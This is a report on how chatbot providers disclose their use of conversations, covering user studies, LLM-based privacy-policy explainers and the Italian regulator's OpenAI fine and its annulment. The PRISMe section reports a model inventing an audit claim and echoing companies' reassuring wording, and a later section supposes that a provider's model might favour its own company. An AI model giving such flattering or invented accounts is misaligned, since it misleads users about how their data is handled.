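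In the 2024 interviews, some people had not opted out of training because they would have lost their chat history. ChatGPT users no longer face that choice and can turn training off in under a minute without losing anything they would notice. Gemini users still lose their chat history if they turn training off, so leaving it on may be a reasonable choice for them. Comparing the two services could show how much this difference matters, but none of these studies did so.

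#### Resignation

Kwesi and colleagues classed 59 of their 354 participants (16.7%) as deeply resigned. One wrote that she could delete her Facebook account but "can't make them delete their copy". In the British survey, 14 people expressed cynicism or distrust of the companies, and one said that even people who avoid the apps are "hoovered up as a data point".

These numbers come from comments that researchers sorted into categories, so they count only people who chose to write about the subject. They also don't show what those people did. Malki and colleagues found that cynicism made some participants more careful about what they typed, while others concluded that their data was already everywhere and stopped trying. All the resigned participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study still used a chatbot for emotional support at least once a month. Resigned people can evidently still disclose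 a lot, but they might equally do so because it helps them and mention resignation only when asked to justify it.

Distrust can also be justified. Someone who said in June 2025 that OpenAI would keep her deleted chats was right, because a court had ordered it to. To learn whether people leave training on out of resignation or convenience, researchers would need to find people who know about the opt-out, ask them what they think it does and how much they mind training, and then check their account settings. Malki and colleagues relied on people's own reports of whether they had opted out.

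## Which ways of presenting the information help people understand it?

Short recaps of the main points look the most promising, along with notices that appear while people are using a chatbot, but the evidence for each comes from a single study. Tools that use a language model to explain policies make people feel much better informed, but researchers have rarely checked whether people are in fact better informed.

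### Six versions of one policy

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* reports a randomised experiment with 293 American parents of children aged 3 to 8. The researchers asked each parent to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone, and to scroll through its privacy policy of about 1,200 words. The parents then answered six multiple-choice questions without looking back at the text. They needed at least five correct answers to pass, which the researchers call an 80% threshold.

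Every parent got the full policy, in one of six designs:

- **Plain text**, with nothing added.
- **Highlighting** of the key statements, including those the quiz covered.
- **Highlighting with explanations** in simpler language beside the highlighted statements.
- **Slide recap**: the plain text, followed by seven illustrated slides that each asked and answered one question.
- **Separate pages**: the highlighted policy, split into six pages.
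- **Separate pages with explanations**.

Parents had to stay on each slide or separate page for at least five seconds. In the slide design and the two designs with explanations, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and retake the quiz. Those who failed twice could not consent. In the other three designs, parents took the quiz once and could consent regardless of their score.

| Design | Passed first time | Passed after the second try | Median time on the policy | Found the process a burden |
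|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | – | 10 seconds | 17% |
| Highlighting | 19% | – | 8 seconds | 19% |
| Highlighting with explanations | 21% | 35% | 39 seconds | 41% |
| Slide recap | 42% | 54% | 70 seconds, including the slides | 31% |
| Separate pages | 31% | – | 55 seconds | 24% |
| Separate pages with explanations | 15% | 44% | 51 seconds | 44% |

The slide recap did best, but its lead over plain text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only reliable difference between any two designs was that the slides did better than the separate pages with explanations. The slides used pictures and simpler wording and repeated the main points just before the quiz, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

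Highlighting alone may have done so little because many parents barely looked at the policy. It takes about five minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but half the parents who saw the highlighted version spent eight seconds or less on it. Few of them could have read even the highlighted sentences.

Parents did best on the question about how to delete a child's data, which 78% answered correctly, perhaps partly from general knowledge. Only 32% correctly answered that a third party would settle disputes outside court with a binding decision, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers. Of those who missed this question and retook the quiz, more than two-thirds got it wrong again.

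Reviewing the policy helped somewhat. Of the 113 parents who retook the quiz, 75 improved their score, but only 29 passed. The parents knew which questions they had got wrong, so picking a different answer at random would have corrected at most about a third of their mistakes. They corrected 45% to 52%, depending on the design. But even in the best design, they changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones.

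Parents were more confident than their quiz scores suggested. In the exit survey, 85% of parents overall agreed with the statement "I feel that I understand the privacy terms", but only 70 of the 293 (24%) had passed the quiz on their first attempt. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because the parents who took the quiz once had seen the correct answers before the survey.

Understanding the policy also made no visible difference to whether parents consented. In the three designs where anyone could consent, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz consented (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who passed. The decision was hypothetical, since the parents were giving feedback on an app their children did not use, and they may also have found the terms acceptable. But the app's developer could not have told from the click which parents had understood the policy.

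### What carries over to chatbots

The KidsZone policy is about a quarter as long as OpenAI's European policy, and the parents were Americans deciding about a children's app, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in Europe. But a click at the end of a sign-up page is no better evidence of understanding for a chatbot than for a children's app.

The slide recap is the easiest design to copy. A chatbot provider could show new users a few short screens covering training, human review, and what happens to deleted chats. This is close to the layered notice the Working Party recommended, except that users have to see the first layer.

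The quiz is a poor model for sign-up. In the designs that required a pass, 84 of the 151 parents had still failed after two attempts, so a chatbot with the same rule would turn away more than half its users. It would probably also exclude people with less schooling at a higher rate, because 12% of parents who had not studied beyond high school passed on the first attempt, compared with 32% of those with a graduate degree, though these subgroups were small. A European provider would gain little legally, since it mostly does not rely on consent.

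A quiz might make sense where the provider needs consent, such as for personalised ads, or explicit consent, such as for health data. Users who refuse then lose one feature rather than the whole service. Providers could also use a quiz with the reader panels that the Working Party suggested.

### When a language model explains the policy

A language model can put legal wording into plain language and answer a reader's particular question. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, tested this with PRISMe, a browser extension they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the user visits a website, PRISMe rates its privacy policy with a green, yellow or red smiley. Clicking the smiley opens a summary of the main problems, and from there the user can see individual ratings or ask questions in a chat.

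The researchers tested it with 22 people in Leipzig and Chemnitz who rarely or never read privacy policies. The participants looked at the policies of a news site and PayPal, compared four online bookshops, and then explored sites of their choice. They gave it an average usability score of 88.9 out of 100, compared with a typical 68 to 70. All of them felt that the simpler language had improved their understanding, and one said that "you don't need a university degree" to follow data protection this way.

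However, the researchers did not quiz the participants or compare them with people who read the policy without the tool, so the study shows only that people felt they understood more. The KidsZone parents' results show that this feeling can differ greatly from test scores. Freiberger and colleagues say that an earlier assistant, built by another team, improved both comprehension and confidence.

The researchers also checked all 368 of PRISMe's chat answers. One included the claim that PayPal's anonymisation undergoes external audits, which the policy did not mention. Another described TikTok as sharing data "with trusted partners to operate and improve the app", repeating the company's reassuring tone.

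To reduce such errors, the researchers added a search program that picked out relevant passages of the policy for the model to base its answer on. If the passages didn't contain enough information, the model had to decline to answer, though it could add general advice labelled as such. The researchers then put 339 of the original questions to the new version, which answered 196 and declined 143.

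| Problem | Original version, 368 answers | Version using retrieved passages, 196 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 5 | 0 |
| Reassuring language taken from the policy | 12 | 0 |
| Relevant information left out | 12 | 5 |
| Answer too general | 8 | 2 |
| Question misunderstood | 4 | 0 |
| Contradictory answer | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong conclusion from the right passage | – | 1 |

The original version also gave 17 poor answers because it had only part of a policy or could not read the policy's links and page layout. The new version gave only one such answer and was more reliable when it did answer, but it declined 43 questions because its search missed the relevant passage or the answer required reading the whole policy. For example, it couldn't answer a question about security measures, although the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls. Someone who got that reply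 could wrongly conclude that the policy didn't mention security.

People who look only at the smiley rating are at greater risk of misplaced trust, because they are less likely to notice a mistake and could be misled if companies learn to write policies that earn a green smiley. Some participants suspected that the chat's answers did not come from the policy and asked for links to the relevant sections, but three others used the chat very little and were often satisfied with the summary and ratings.

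### Should companies write complete policies for machines to read?

Pałka, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies*, argue that the law should stop asking for short policies. Their argument has four steps:

1. The GDPR requires policies to be both complete and easy to understand, and with human readers, more of one means less of the other.
2. Companies can use the demand for brevity as an excuse to leave things out.
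3. Language models can now summarise a long document or find one fact in it.
4. But a model can't report what the company never wrote down, so the law should require full detail and relax the demand for readability.

One proposal is a table with a separate row for each way a company uses each type of data, giving the source, legal basis and storage period. A second table would cover each recipient. In the proposal's example, a made-up food delivery company called Orderoo lists seven purposes for an email address alone, from logging in to advertising, and names each company that receives it.

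PRISMe's results support the fourth step. Of the 143 questions that the new version declined, 45 concerned information outside the policy and 42 concerned points on which the policy was too vague. These 87 questions are about a quarter of the 339 asked, and a better model could not have answered them reliably from the same text. Some would remain unanswerable under any policy, such as requests to recommend other websites. But someone who wants to know whether OpenAI uses her location to suggest topics has the problem Pałka and colleagues describe, because OpenAI doesn't state which types of data it uses for which activities.

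To test the third step, Pałka and colleagues pasted Orderoo's policy into ChatGPT in autumn 2023 and asked six questions. They ran each question ten times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a short prompt and a longer one that told the model not to omit anything.

| Question | GPT-3.5, either prompt | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does Orderoo process about me? | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
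| For what purposes does it use my email address? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Who does it share my location with? | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| What data does it process on the basis of consent, and why? | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| What data does it share with Facebook? | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Does it share my data with insurers? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Neither model added information from outside the document. Most errors were omissions in answers that required combining paragraphs from throughout the policy. The longer prompt made GPT-4 slightly worse.

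These models are three years old, and a current one would probably get all six questions right on a document this short, so the scores are a weak objection to the proposal today. Omissions still matter, because someone who asks what data she has consented to share and gets three of the five items can't tell from the answer that the list is incomplete, and has no reason to ask again. PRISMe's second version also left out relevant information in five of its 196 answers.

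A larger objection is that people have to think of what to ask. The woman in Leeds would not think to ask whether giving a thumbs up overrides her opt-out, because she has no reason to suspect that it might. PRISMe suggests questions for this reason, and some participants asked only those. If privacy policies were allowed to be less readable, people without such a tool would also be worse off than they are now.

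A company could avoid the conflict with a layered notice that puts the full tables behind a plain summary. Regulators and campaigners could then check individual rows against what the company does, even if ordinary users never ask anything.

### Asking a chatbot about its own provider

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly answer questions about their policies with more text. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies*, a list of help articles, includes one on the Privacy Center in ChatGPT. Anthropic publishes answers to common questions next to its terms. OpenAI sends questions about its European policy to its support team or an email address. Neither company appears to have a dedicated tool that answers questions about its own policy and shows the passage each answer is based on.

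Users can ask ChatGPT or Claude to explain how their data is used, and some already use chatbots this way. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who found privacy statements so long and difficult that she had AI summarise them. But OpenAI warns in its policy that people should not rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output, which includes ChatGPT's answers about what OpenAI does with their chats. Asking also creates another stored chat.

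The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it trains the model, writes its instructions and benefits when users feel comfortable enough to keep typing. The model could be biased without the provider intending it. PRISMe's model picked up companies' reassuring language even though the researchers had instructed it to act as a data protection expert on an ethics council. None of these studies tested whether a provider's model describes its own company more favorably than it describes competitors.

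Providers also write their own privacy policies, so the conflict is not new. But a policy is public and the same for everyone, so a regulator or journalist can compare it with what the company does. A chatbot's answer goes to one person and may be different the next time. The risk is smaller when a company uses its model to draft text that staff can check before publication. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* mentions that Claude helped simplify some of its consumer terms.

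A user can reduce the risk by giving the policy to another company's model and asking it to quote the relevant passage. PRISMe uses an OpenAI model, so it wouldn't be fully independent when judging OpenAI's policy.

### What users say they want to know

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users of generative AI, whom they recruited between August and October 2025, and asked 20 of them to sketch how companies should present privacy information. The participants wanted answers to fairly concrete questions:

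- Nine wanted to know who could get access to their data, including outside companies.
- Five wanted to know what the company stores, trains on or infers about them.
- Four wanted independent evaluations of companies' practices, and one compared these to organic food certification.

Two of the nine also wondered whether something they had typed might appear in an answer to someone else. OpenAI's list of "vendors and service providers" would not fully answer the question about access, and its policy does not mention that a model might repeat a user's words.

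Most participants wanted a short summary before they started using a tool, and more detail and control afterwards. All 20 sketches included fixed elements, such as labels, and eight also had interactive ones, such as questions and answers. Eight participants wanted a brief explanation whenever they changed a setting, with a chance to confirm or reverse the choice. Others suggested showing at all times whether training is on, or repeating a warning, like the one on a cigarette packet, each time the app opens.

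These are preferences, and the researchers did not test whether the designs would improve understanding. People might soon start clicking away a warning that appears at every launch. Shorter text is not always better either. Freiberger and colleagues cite one experiment in which highlighting critical practices raised awareness, and another in which removing well-known facts lowered awareness overall. Pałka and colleagues cite a third, in which simplified policies had almost no effect on understanding.

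Clearer wording also wouldn't fix the lack of trust. Eight of the 21 participants doubted companies' privacy information. One had looked at the settings in ChatGPT and Copilot, but did not "have a lot of faith in those toggle switches". Independent audits could help, since users cannot check for themselves what a switch does.

### Notices in the middle of a chat

A notice can also appear when someone is about to send sensitive information. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and asked ten computer science students to use it for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a rental contract. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

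In the first session, none of the students disguised any information or looked for the privacy settings. In the second, a panel appeared when they tried to send a message containing certain types of personal data. The panel listed each item and offered to remove it, replace it with a fake value or make it less specific. It also had shortcuts to the training and memory settings.

Eight of the ten students then noticed or explored the settings, five used at least one, and four opted out of training. Before sending their messages, three removed or disguised everything the panel flagged, and five did so for some items. The students had known ChatGPT for one to three years, so inexperience probably doesn't explain why they ignored the settings earlier. But the panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The data was also invented, and ten computer science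 students can't represent ordinary users.

The study also shows that a helpful notice can mislead. The researchers deliberately left some information unflagged, including health and financial details. Only one student looked for and removed it, although the panel warned that its list might be incomplete. Four others noticed unflagged details or suspected there were some, but did nothing about them. If the woman in Leeds used a similar tool that flagged her name but not her diabetes, she might assume the diabetes was fine to share.

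Another student stopped using the panel to disguise information after he opted out of training, because he trusted OpenAI's promise not to train on it. In the real ChatGPT, opting out doesn't stop storage, human review for abuse or legal demands for the data. A notice that mentions only training may therefore encourage people to share more.

### Changing the default

One student in the same study said she would opt out of training but left it on after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's. She may have made an informed choice, or the provider's wording may have persuaded her. Four others also left it on, most without giving a reason.

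Such inertia helps the provider when training is on by default. If it were off, people who never noticed the setting would keep their conversations out of training, and the provider would have to explain the benefits well enough for users to turn it on. None of these studies tested a different default, but providers can clearly run a chatbot that way, as Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats by default until 2025. A well-timed notice does not remove the provider's advantage if the switch starts at "On", as it did in Anthropic's pop-up.

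### When the choice itself is poor

Better wording helps when people have a good option but don't know about it. ChatGPT's training switch is an example, since users lose almost nothing by turning it off. If it were named "Train future models on my chats" instead of "Improve the model for everyone", people would learn more from the name than from several paragraphs in a policy.

Clearer wording cannot give users an option the provider does not offer. A Gemini user cannot keep her chat history without contributing to training, because one setting controls both. Someone with a health question cannot get it answered without employees being able to read it, but if she knows this, she can remove identifying details or ask elsewhere.

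This could also partly explain why parents who understood the KidsZone policy consented as often as those who didn't. They could only accept all the terms or refuse the app, so even parents who knew about the rule on disputes could not reject just that rule. In Cao and colleagues' design sessions, seven of the 20 participants asked for finer permissions, such as separate choices about who receives their data and what the company may use it for. Some wanted permissions that expire after a set time.

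When someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up in ChatGPT, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI could show a message at that point that explains this and asks whether to go ahead. Or it could record the thumbs up and leave the conversation out of training, so that users have one less exception to learn.

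## How have European regulators and courts judged these disclosures?

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly because OpenAI had not clearly told people about using personal data for training in ChatGPT's early privacy policy. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, finding that the case belonged to the Irish authority. The court did not consider whether the policy was clear enough.

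### Does the law require users to understand?

The Working Party interpreted Article 12 of the GDPR to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand a privacy notice. This duty concerns how a company writes and presents the information. The GDPR sets no minimum share of users who must get the facts right, and a company doesn't break the law just because someone misreads its policy or never opens it. The low scores in Nirschl and colleagues' survey therefore do not prove a breach.

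The company must be able to show that it complies, though, and the Working Party recommended user panels as one way to do so. The Italian authority judged what people could work out from ChatGPT's policy by reading the text itself, without testing it on readers.

The intended audience also affects how clear a disclosure must be. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, and under recital 58 of the GDPR, information addressed to children should be easy for a child to understand.

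People's actual knowledge matters more when a company relies on legitimate interests, because the balancing test considers what people reasonably expect. The EDPB warned in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, that people do not necessarily expect their data to be used to develop AI just because a privacy policy mentions it. A provider could therefore disclose everything Article 13 requires and still have a weak case for training on conversations if hardly any users know about it.

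### The Italian ban of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, began an investigation, and on 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, and had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. It was also concerned that ChatGPT made false statements about people and had no age check.

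On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. Several concerned information:

- OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining training to users and to people who had never used ChatGPT.
- It had to link to the notice where people could read it before signing up, and show it to existing users when they next logged in.
- It had to stop citing contract as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interests.
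- It had to give both groups a way to object.
- It had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by the end of that month, which included all of these except the campaign. It had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis, added text on training, moved the links and created a form for Europeans who wanted to object. Christakis, in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), thinks OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. OpenAI, however, told the Garante that users could opt out of training through its support team from the day ChatGPT launched, and through an online form from February 2023. But it confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened.

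As part of the campaign, the newspaper La Repubblica published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer on 15 May, and OpenAI bought space in two national newspapers. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it and that the campaign was too small to reach the public. OpenAI called this a misunderstanding, said it had no marketing department at the time, and offered to run a new campaign.

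### What the Garante found wrong with the policy

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, heard OpenAI in April and announced the fine on 20 December. It explained its reasons in *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which assesses the policy in force on the day of the ban.

| Objection | OpenAI's defence | The Garante's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The policy was only in English, and people could not read it before entering their details | ChatGPT's interface was also only in English, and Italy was not a target market | Upheld, because OpenAI had offered the service to people in the EU from its launch |
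| Users could not tell that OpenAI trained on their chats | The policy gave "improve" and "conduct research" as purposes, and a pop-up warned that trainers might review chats | Most online services say they "improve", so few readers would think of AI training. A pop-up can only supplement the policy |
| People who did not use ChatGPT learned nothing about training | OpenAI had published more than 170 posts, papers and articles since 2016 | An average person had no reason to look for research papers |

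When it opened the proceedings, the Garante had also objected that OpenAI listed all its types of data and then all its purposes without connecting the two, and that the policy treated "anonymised" and "de-identified" data alike. OpenAI replied that it had meant data that was not fully anonymised and was therefore still personal. Both complaints fit the evidence from readers. Unconnected lists confused most of Mori and colleagues' participants, and the term "de-identified" confused most of Tang and colleagues' participants.

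The pop-up was OpenAI's best argument. It appeared before people's first chat, so it reached users who would never have opened the policy. It was also more direct about human review than OpenAI's current policy. The Garante still ruled that the required information must appear in the policy first and that notices elsewhere can only supplement it. This protects people who want to check the details later, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that few people open policies. If another regulator adopted this view, OpenAI's defence of Project Lily would also be weaker, because the company pointed to a help page.

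OpenAI also argued that it had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular, that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, and that it received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights in the first four months. The Garante answered that the GDPR applies regardless of how successful a service is. It also found that the missing information had made it impossible for people to exercise their rights, which weakens OpenAI's argument about the lack of complaints.

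The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks together. The Garante considered transparency the most serious of these.
- €5.68 million for not running the campaign as ordered.
- €320,000 for reporting the data leak to the Irish authority but not to the Garante.

The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante treated OpenAI's later changes, including a new policy that took effect in February 2024, as mitigating factors. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign.

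### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, including that it had not broken the transparency rules. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first ground, that the Garante had no power to decide the case, and did not examine the other nine.

The dispute was about the GDPR's "one-stop-shop". If a company has its main or only establishment in an EU country and its use of data affects people in several member states, that country's authority leads the supervision. For example, a student in Rome who thinks OpenAI's policy hides that contractors read chats could complain to the Garante, but the Irish Data Protection Commission would normally lead the investigation and draft the decision. The Garante could object to the draft, and the EDPB would settle any dispute that remained. If a company has no EU establishment, each national authority can act on its own territory.

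OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, four days after the data leak, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante issued its decision almost nine months later.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024. It had sent Ireland only the matters that it considered ongoing, such as false statements about people and whether legitimate interests was a valid basis for training. The court rejected this distinction for several reasons:

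- In a 2019 opinion, the EDPB had said that authorities must transfer any pending case when a company establishes itself in the EU, unless they have already reached a final decision.
- The EDPB had written that its opinion concerned "mainly" continuing breaches, which implied that it could also cover finished ones.
- Authorities would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before they knew who had the power to decide, which would create uncertainty.
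- Other authorities investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

The Garante's own decision reflects the uncertainty. The regulator treated the transparency breach as complete on the day ChatGPT launched, but when setting the fine, it described the same breach as lasting until the ban four months later. Either way, the breach had ended more than ten months before Ireland took over.

Accounts of the ruling written before the court's reasons became public on 28 May can be misleading. Christakis wrote just after the ruling that it overturned the "substance" of the Garante's decision, although he noted that the reasons were not yet available. On 31 March the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), which represented OpenAI, correctly announced that the court had ruled in the company's favour, but it did not explain the grounds, and a reader could easily conclude that the court had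 approved OpenAI's disclosures. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the merits remain open.

In June PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

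### Can Ireland judge the old policy?

ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take over the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, doubt that it can. An authority takes the lead on a company's case because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI's launch policy was no longer in force by the time the company was established in Ireland. If they are right, the ruling took the case away from Italy without giving any other authority the power to decide it.

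They use DeepSeek to show the wider risk. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company separately, because it has no establishment in the EU. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an EU office and have it recognised shortly before the first fine, and every pending case would then have to move to the country where the office is.

The court assumed that the receiving authority could carry on with a transferred case, but it did not explain how that would work for breaches that had already ended. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may need to settle the question. The question makes little difference to OpenAI's current policy, which the Irish regulator can clearly examine.

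### The ChatGPT taskforce and the Irish regulator

The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 so that national authorities could coordinate their ChatGPT investigations. In its May 2024 report, whose findings it called "preliminary views", the taskforce wrote that OpenAI should inform users clearly and demonstrably that it may train on what they type. The taskforce treated this as a factor in the balancing test for legitimate interests, so a provider that hides the information risks losing its legal basis as well as breaching Article 13.

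The taskforce also observed that people are likely to believe ChatGPT's answers whether or not they are accurate, and said OpenAI should therefore explain that the model works with probabilities and that its answers have limited reliability. According to the Garante, the taskforce added that such a warning does not release OpenAI from its separate duty to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI argued that it had warned users in a pop-up since launch and that no language model can be 100% accurate.

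Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT. After the Italian fine, an official at another country's authority told Christakis that its decision was ready, but no such decision had appeared by March 2026. In June, PPC Land still counted the Italian decision as the only final one on the launch of a generative AI service.

The Irish regulator has had more effect through negotiation. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, and by the time it started in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection process. In September 2024 X agreed to permanently stop using Europeans' posts to train Grok, which ended the Irish regulator's court case. Neither outcome produced a ruling on what a notice must include.

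Critics consider the Irish regulator too lenient. According to PPC Land, noyb calculated that the regulator had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had announced against large companies. The figure partly reflects the companies' appeals, which can delay payment for years, so it is weak evidence about how strictly the regulator judges privacy policies. The WhatsApp case is more relevant because it concerned transparency. Other authorities objected to the Irish draft decision, and the EDPB required a substantially higher fine.

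### Other rulings on AI companies

The Garante has also fined smaller chatbot companies, so PPC Land's description of the OpenAI fine as the only one for a generative AI launch can give the wrong impression. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because its privacy policy was inadequate. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, €158,000. Radiocor, an Italian news agency, reported that the Garante had found shortcomings in the privacy notice, the protection of children and the age checks. The company had also been late to appoint an EU representative, which companies without an EU establishment generally need. Its apparent lack of an EU establishment probably explains why Italy could handle the case itself.

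The Garante has also blocked DeepSeek in Italy since January 2025. It had asked the company what data it collects and why. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante found its answers wholly insufficient.

Meta had more success in Germany. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop the company from training AI on public posts. The court counted in Meta's favour that it had announced its plans in 2024, informed users through its apps and given them a way to object. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern private conversations.

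### The joint check on transparency in 2026

The 25 authorities taking part in the EDPB's 2026 action on Articles 12 to 14 are contacting organisations in different sectors. Each authority can choose formal enforcement or a fact-finding exercise, which may lead to an investigation. In the second half of the year, they were due to compare their findings and combine them in a report for the EDPB to adopt.

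The EDPB's announcement contains no results and does not mention chatbots, and at least one authority, in Brandenburg, Germany, is concentrating on recruitment agencies instead. The EDPB adopted the report on its 2025 action, on the right to erasure, in 2026, so the transparency report will probably follow in 2027. That report may help chatbot providers mainly by showing what wording authorities accept as clear in other industries.

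### The UK regulator's position

In December 2024, the Information Commissioner responded to a series of consultations on generative AI. The regulator described training on data copied from the web as "invisible" processing, because people do not know it is happening. It expected developers to be considerably more transparent, and warned that those who leave people unable to use their rights would struggle to pass the balancing test for legitimate interests. This is close to the taskforce's view.

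The regulator has applied this approach to Meta, which paused its British training plans in 2024 at the regulator's request. Meta then made it simpler to object and gave people longer to do so. The regulator let Meta go ahead but said that it had not approved the training and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

Since Brexit, the one-stop-shop has not covered the UK, so the regulator can decide a case about OpenAI's policy without waiting for Ireland.

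### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would relax a company's duty to inform people about its use of their data when its relationship with them is simple and involves little data, and it has reason to assume they already know who it is and why it uses the data. The exemption would not apply if the company passes the data to other recipients or sends it outside the EU. OpenAI does both, so it would still have to give users the full information.

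The Commission's text would make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests for AI training, but it would also require them to provide "enhanced transparency" and a right to object that they could not override by citing compelling grounds. The Commission did not define "enhanced transparency", so regulators would have to decide what providers must tell people beyond what Article 13 already requires. The EU institutions have yet to agree on a common text, so the wording may still change.
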